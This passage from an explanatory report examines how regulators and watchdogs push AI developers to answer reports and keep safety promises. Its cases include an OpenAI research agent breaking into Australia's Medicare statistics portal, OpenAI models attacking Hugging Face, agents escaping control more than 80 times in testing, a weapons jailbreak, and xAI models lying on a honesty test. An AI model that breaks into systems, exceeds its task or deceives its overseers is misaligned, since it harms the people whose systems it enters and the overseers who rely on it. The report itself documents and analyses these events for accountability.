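A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company had been "fully cooperating" with what the spokesperson called a voluntary request. The European Commission (2024) explained the rules that spring, when it sent questions to X that also covered generative AI. A first request is voluntary in the sense that, if a company ignores it, the Commission has to repeat it as a formal decision before it can impose daily penalties. But the Commission can fine a company straight away for an incomplete or misleading answer. Microsoft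 therefore took a greater legal risk by answering incompletely than it would have by not answering. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model developer that ignores its first request, which avoids this odd result.

The Commission sent its binding letter nine weeks after its first. It does not appear to have announced a fine or opened formal proceedings over the missing documents, so Microsoft probably supplied them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the documents led Microsoft to make Bing safer.

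### DeepSeek

In January 2025 Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January the Garante gave the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot 20 days to say what personal data they collected, where they got it, why they used it, and whether they stored it in China.

The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply entirely insufficient. On 30 January, two days after sending its questions, it ordered the companies to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

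The Garante could act quickly because DeepSeek had answered and rejected its authority, which made clear that waiting would be pointless. When a company says nothing, a regulator usually has to let the deadline pass, because the company may still be preparing its reply.

The block was only partly effective. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by 29 January, the day before the order, and it was unclear who had removed it. The removal made the app harder for new users to install, but existing users could keep using it, and press reports at the time said the website still worked. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its latest model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it without sending data to the company.

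### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that offers facial recognition to law enforcement. It has collected more than 30 billion photos from the internet and converted each into a biometric code, according to the law firm Hunton. The Dutch data protection authority investigated Clearview on its own initiative and received several complaints from people about their data rights, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Among other problems, Clearview did not tell people what data it held about them when they asked.

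Clearview carried on after the investigation. In a decision dated 16 May 2024 and announced on 3 September, the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, ordered it to stop, and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if it did not. Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview said it was not subject to EU privacy law and called the decision "unenforceable", Tech Monitor reports.

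Clearview had some reason for confidence. Regulators in three other EU countries and Britain had already fined it more than $50 million in total, and the Dutch authority saw no sign that these fines had changed its behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Werner (2024) reports in *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, a company blog post updated in August 2025, that Clearview had not paid the Dutch fine by mid-2025 and that the further penalty was accruing. This is weaker evidence than a statement from the regulator, but it fits Clearview's stated position.

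The cap on the further penalty is also a weakness. Once Clearview owes the full €5.1 million, a sixth of the original fine, the penalty under that order stops growing, however long the company fails to comply.

The Dutch authority therefore turned to Dutch organisations, which it could reach more easily, and warned them that they could expect heavy fines if they used Clearview. The warning may keep Clearview out of the Dutch market, but it does not remove anyone's photo from the database.

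The authority also said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is breaking EU privacy law, have the authority to stop it, and don't. Biometric Update took him to be referring to Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive. A personal fine might worry someone who has property in Europe or wants to travel there. The authority does not appear to have announced such a fine, and collecting one from a manager in the United States could be as hard as collecting from the company.

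### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly (2026). Some images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

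Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and asked it to explain how people had been able to share such images on this scale. It opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open (Ofcom, 2026).

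X announced a remedy ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, but Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open almost eleven months after it began.

Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with services where users share content with each other. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but it warned in February that the Act's coverage of AI chatbots is limited. A researcher who finds that a standalone chatbot produces the same images may have a weaker case under the Act than someone who finds them on X.

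The European Commission opened its own investigation under the DSA in late January. X has to assess the risks of its service every year and publish the results. Vergnolle studied its three reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X might argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by deciding that it falls outside their reports.

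Regulators can easily miss a risk that a company omits from its report, because the company has still filed on time. Outsiders can help by comparing the company's products with the risks its reports cover, which requires no access to the model.

The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. Vergnolle notes that the Commission faces intense pressure from the American government to enforce the DSA less strictly. X has, however, dealt with the Commission on other breaches of the DSA. In July the Commission approved X's plan to correct them, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

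Outside groups have also influenced Ofcom's dealings with X over illegal hate and terrorist content. Before X made commitments on this content in May, at least eight organisations, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Tech Against Terrorism, had given Ofcom evidence, and none of them needed X to answer them first. Ofcom (2026) says it reviewed this evidence independently.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

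Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. No outsider had reported the break-in, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of it only when OpenAI wrote in September.

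Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
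| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs after its models attacked Hugging Face. It waited about four weeks, then emailed the inbox where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. This is the same route an unknown researcher would use, and OpenAI's report met some of the same obstacles. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then checked for an ordinary vulnerability first, and took several more days to tell the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

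Soon after the incident became public, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for both the unauthorised access and its response. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Chief executive Sam Altman did not attend.

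The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. On 10 November the government announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plans include "significant penalties". Legislation is due in 2027.

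A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Suppose Australian law had given OpenAI five days to report the incident after recording it, the limit that the EU's Code of Practice sets for serious cybersecurity breaches. Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did but still 59 days after the break-in. To shorten the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents closely enough to notice the break-in when it happened.

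### Why some companies responded and others did not

| Company | What it had at stake locally | What the government used | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A large European business | A binding request, backed by fines | Probably supplied the documents |
| DeepSeek | Italian users, but no Italian operation that it acknowledged | An order to stop processing data | Denied that European law applied |
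| Clearview AI | No European office or customers, by its own account | Fines and an order to stop | Rejected the decision and apparently did not pay |
| X | Many users and a European subsidiary | Formal investigations | Announced new safeguards within ten days |
| OpenAI | Australian customers and government goodwill | Public criticism and a parliamentary inquiry | Apologised, gave more detail and sent an executive |

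The companies that made concessions all had a business to protect in the regulator's jurisdiction. Clearview could ignore the Dutch authority because it had little to lose in the Netherlands. For a similar reason, the Australian review recommends encouraging leading AI companies to establish research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" over them.

Ofcom has had a similar experience with a larger group of companies. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and together they paid £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs if a company has assets in Britain, but otherwise it may have to trace assets abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise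 the judgment. Most of the services Ofcom has pursued so far are small and based overseas, and it expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

Legal powers had a limited effect. The Dutch authority could impose a large fine but not collect it. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, yet it got an apology and testimony from a senior executive. But it had to wait until OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in. Public criticism can make a company explain an incident once people know about it, but a legal duty to report can reveal the incident in the first place.

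Powers to demand information also work badly if the penalty for ignoring them is small. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and only £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information. Ofcom could prove the lack of age checks without the company's help, because anyone can see whether a website checks visitors' ages. An AI developer whose internal records hold the only proof of a breach would gain far more by ignoring a request and risking only the smaller fine.

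Publicity helped with X and OpenAI, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the regulators' actions. The Grok images were already a scandal when Ofcom contacted X, so X might have changed Grok anyway. Three months earlier, X's sister company xAI, which develops Grok, had sent only an automated reply to a researcher who privately reported a weapons jailbreak. Bad publicity had much less effect on Clearview, which had kept the same practices despite fines in several countries.

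If a regulator cannot reach a company, it may be able to reach businesses that the company depends on. Most people in Italy would have installed DeepSeek's app through stores run by Apple and Google. Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which can cut off a service's income from Britain or block the service there. It can currently do this only while the service is breaching its duties. A company can therefore ignore Ofcom for months, fix the problem just before the case reaches court, and leave its fine unpaid without risking a block. Griffiths suggests letting courts order these measures for non-payment alone and making urgent interim orders easier to obtain.

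These cases probably make AI companies look more defiant than they usually are. A regulator has little reason to announce that a company answered its letter on time, so the public mostly hears about disputes. Clearview is a poor guide to how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would treat a European fine, since all three sell widely in Europe. DeepSeek is a better guide to how developers that publish their models' weights from abroad would respond to regulators.

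A researcher whose report has gone unanswered should therefore look for a regulator in a place where the developer has offices or paying customers. Some flaws are also easier for a regulator to act on than others. Journalists, campaigners and officials could see Grok's images on X and judge them for themselves. But a regulator that receives a universal jailbreak has to find someone who can reproduce it and assess the answers, and it may need the developer's records to show that the company knew about the flaw.

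## Reports to American state authorities

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher looking for an authority with jurisdiction over a developer will often turn to that state. Since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow their own published safety policies. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit monitor, accused OpenAI of breaking this law, but almost ten months later there is no public decision.

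### What SB 53 requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety policy, and only they can be fined.

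Outsiders usually cannot measure how much computing went into a model, so they may not know whether the law covers it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

A large developer's policy, called a frontier AI framework, must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

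The developer must follow its framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

In the running example, only the universal jailbreak's help with weapons clearly fits the definition of catastrophic risk. A criminal who uses the chatbot to write malware is overseeing it, so the second category probably does not apply. A Michigan bill would cover any cyberattack "assisted by" a model. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* favors California's narrower wording, which clearly excludes security tests directed by a person.

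SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but does not require them to reply. A developer that ignored a jailbreak report would be at more legal risk if its framework promised to investigate such reports, but it can avoid this added risk by leaving the promise out.

### The reporting portal

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

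- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

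A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, through a secure portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. They must give the date, describe what happened, explain why it qualifies, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, which outsiders will often struggle to determine.

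The law requires Cal OES to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. On its web page, Cal OES does not promise to acknowledge a report or tell the sender what happened. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This summary may leave out reports from the public that Cal OES chose not to review.

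The definition of an incident excludes most of what outside researchers find. A jailbreak that has not hurt anyone does not qualify, however dangerous it looks. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, by the state's assessment, even the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell short of the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

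OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants California to expand it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring and stronger security while companies train and test their models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them. The proposal would help the state learn about escapes during testing, but it would not give outsiders a better way to report jailbreaks.

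### The Midas Project's allegation

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. At that level, the policy called for safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

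The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had not followed its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

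The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked this ability. It added that if the policy was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

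The Midas Project needed only public documents to make a plausible case, but those documents cannot settle the case. A court could decide what the policy meant by reading it, but to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, the court would probably want OpenAI's internal test results and the reasoning of OpenAI's experts.

OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses reasonable, honest mistakes in what a company says about its compliance, but makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework. An honest misreading would probably still reduce the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

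The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have said anything more about GPT-5.3-Codex by 5 December, 298 days after Nolan's article on the allegation. The Midas Project may not have filed a formal complaint, and SB 53 does not create a procedure for one. The Cal OES portal is for incidents, so someone who finds a broken promise has to write to the attorney general or go public.

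A second allegation came in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The evidence was simpler than for the first. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with laws such as SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

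According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

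This allegation looks stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether a safety report lists a tier. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That argument would not help much on loss of control, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. OpenAI either did not do the assessment it had promised or left out the result. Its best defence may be that the safety reports covered the same risk in other words.

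### What the attorney general has done since

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face attack. His office announced an investigative subpoena at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). At about the same time, Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

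In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

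Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI acknowledged the attack, and the court has not yet ruled. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. These older laws let Bonta ask the court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. SB 53 could still matter, because a company can break the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of not following its internal policies, an accusation similar to the Midas Project's argument. There is no public evidence that Bonta's office got the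 idea from the Midas Project.

Differences between the two matters probably affected how quickly the office acted. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim of an attack that OpenAI had admitted, while the GPT-5.3-Codex matter was a dispute about the meaning of a policy, with no known victim. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) confirms that the investigation began after the attack.

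Attorneys general in other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. In August, 15 states said they wanted answers from the company about Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, Iowa and seven other states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those in the states' earlier cases against Meta. A researcher who gets no answer from one attorney general can therefore try another, particularly one who is already investigating the company.

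### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like California, New York applies its law to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical incident in New York within 72 hours of discovering it, according to the payments news site The Paypers (2026). California allows 15 days. The maximum fine in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

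Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check how the company concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which the Midas Project could not do.

Neither law is likely to help someone much if a company ignores their jailbreak report. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* groups both with SB 53 because all three describe catastrophic risk in much the same way, with the same threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An outsider can write to the attorney general in either state, as in California. While the federal bills are still before Congress, these state laws are the main American rules that make a developer's safety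 promises legally binding.

### How much a fine would hurt

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. This is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The second developer could be fined up to $600 million under the EU AI Act.

The total depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not explain. If a court found that OpenAI should have published risk tiers for all three models in the September allegation, the maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation. It would be $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each model, which is 0.06 percent of $20 billion.

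A large company will not delay an important model to avoid fines this small. It might do so to avoid a court finding that it had broken its safety promises, because customers, investors and other regulators would notice. But a court can make that finding only if the attorney general sues and the case does not settle first.

### Who should be able to sue

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a fine. The Midas Project can gather evidence and publicise it, but cannot make the attorney general investigate, explain a decision or meet a deadline. The Unfair Competition Law allows private lawsuits, but only by people who have lost money or property, and a researcher who notices a missing risk assessment normally hasn't lost either.

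Employees have more power. Developers may not use a contract to stop staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. These employees can sue over retaliation, and the company may have to pay their legal fees if they win. At a large developer, they can also report anonymously within the company, which must then update them monthly. The legislature therefore allowed private lawsuits to protect people who report breaches, but not to enforce developers' safety promises.

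Leaving enforcement to attorneys general has advantages over allowing private lawsuits. Attorneys general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, so they can drop a weak allegation without putting the company through a trial. They can also keep dangerous technical details confidential during an investigation. Private lawsuits might come from competitors, or from lawyers hoping for a settlement.

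Private lawsuits would be a particular problem under SB 53 because each developer writes the rules it has to follow. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies can choose their rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." If every specific promise exposed companies to a lawsuit, they would make fewer promises and word them more vaguely. Enforcement by an attorney general creates a weaker form of the same incentive.

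The argument for a private right to sue is that an attorney general may not act. The office has limited staff and many other laws to enforce, and its priorities can change after an election. A law about catastrophic risk is meant to prevent the deaths that would give someone a reason to sue, so waiting for a victim to sue makes little sense. Private plaintiffs already bring complaints where they can claim harm, and five did so against OpenAI in the same week as the eight states.

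California already has a compromise in Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. A private group that finds a violation must notify the company and public prosecutors, and can sue if no prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days. Under a similar rule, a notice from the Midas Project on 10 February would have let it sue in mid-April if the attorney general had not acted by then.

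Proposition 65 has also led to many lawsuits over minor violations, partly because private groups keep a share of the penalties. Companies settle these lawsuits to avoid legal costs. A version for AI could avoid this problem by letting private groups seek only a court order requiring a company to follow its framework. That would work well for the September allegation, since the court could order OpenAI to publish the missing tiers. It would work less well for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the court would first have to resolve a technical dispute about autonomy, and OpenAI might replace the model before the case ended.

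A smaller change would require the attorney general to answer detailed allegations within a fixed time, say 90 days, and to give reasons for closing a case. The office could still keep an active investigation secret by replying only that the matter remained open. Under this rule, the Midas Project would at least have known by mid-May whether the state had rejected its first allegation.

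## Public monitoring of company commitments

A monitor can still publish its findings if neither the company nor an authority responds. The company cannot delay publication by staying silent, because the monitor can report the silence as one of its results. But publication only puts pressure on a company that cares what customers, investors, staff or politicians think.

### How monitors check a promise

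Monitors start by listing what a company has promised in its safety policies, signed pledges and public statements. For each promise, they then need a test that an outsider can carry out. A promise to say which governments helped test a model is easy to check by looking for their names in the model's safety report, but no outsider can test a promise to take safety seriously. Monitors should choose the test before they look at the evidence, so that they cannot pick a standard they already know the company will fail.

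The next step is to ask the company. The Midas Project, which keeps a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, did this in February 2026 after Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance, so the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher describes the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

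A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a document on how a company built and tested a model). The release suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Because Google had replied, the Midas Project could report both the missing document and an explanation that anyone could compare with later events.

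If a company does not answer, the monitor can record that or, as Stanford University's researchers do, prepare the company's report itself. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their models and six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, for which the researchers prepared the reports. A company therefore cannot avoid assessment by ignoring the request, although it may lose credit for good practices it has never made public.

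### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known public grading of AI companies. The fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the areas they knew about from A+ to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

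Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also emailed each company a survey on 20 April. Almost half the questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

A company that ignores the survey loses marks directly, because answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If every indicator in an area had equal weight, the difference between the best and worst mark for answering would change a company's overall score by only 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

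The indirect effect is probably larger, because when a company does not answer the survey, the experts have only public evidence. Meta, for example, keeps its full whistleblowing policy private but described it in the survey. If a company with an equally good private policy had not answered, the experts might have assumed that it had no policy.

The table shows how scores have changed since the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and whether each company answered the survey.

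| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (no answer) | 2.67 (answered) | 2.66 (answered) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (answered) | 2.31 (answered) | 2.28 (answered) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (no answer) | 2.08 (answered) | 2.01 (answered) |
| Meta | 1.06 (no answer) | 1.10 (no answer) | 1.32 (answered) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (answered) | 1.12 (answered) | 0.88 (answered) |
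| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (no answer) | 0.87 (no answer) |
| xAI | 1.23 (answered) | 1.17 (answered) | 0.65 (no answer) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (no answer) | 1.02 (no answer) | 0.47 (no answer) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (no answer) |

Whether companies answer the survey cannot explain most of the changes in their scores, because DeepSeek has never answered and its score still rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55. All three companies that started answering did improve their scores, and xAI's score fell by 0.52 when it stopped answering.

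The Index also changed between its last two editions. Two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Small changes in score therefore mean little, and even the letter grades can be unclear. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Meta and xAI had almost the same score in the winter edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), then reacted in opposite ways. The index advised Meta to complete the survey, take part in international voluntary standards efforts and sign the EU's Code of Practice. Meta completed the next survey and published a more detailed safety framework. By June 2026, it had not signed the Code or submitted a report under the G7 countries' voluntary scheme for AI developers.

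The Index plausibly led Meta to respond to the survey, since no law required a response and the institute had specifically asked for one. It is a weaker explanation for the new framework, because SB 53 had taken effect in January and the experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle.

xAI had answered the survey in every earlier edition. When reporters asked about its grade in December 2025, it sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It then ignored the 2026 survey. A poor grade may have made xAI less willing to cooperate, but it has not explained why it stopped answering.

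### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025.

The Midas Project checked each company at the deadline and found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Four more companies have since signed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025.

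xAI had published only a draft by the February deadline, and Gallagher writes that it consisted largely of placeholders. The company set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as the Midas Project pointed out at the time (Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

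A fuller framework followed in late August, six months after the Seoul deadline, in which xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher disagrees, arguing that loss of control is probably a greater risk with models that work as agents. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

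The Midas Project's criticism may have led xAI to act sooner, but legal requirements explain the timing at least as well. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice that summer. xAI updated its framework again on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that the framework complied with that law (xAI, 2025).

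The Midas Project named Mistral in February 2025, but sixteen months later the company still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither had Z.ai, which also signed at Seoul.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

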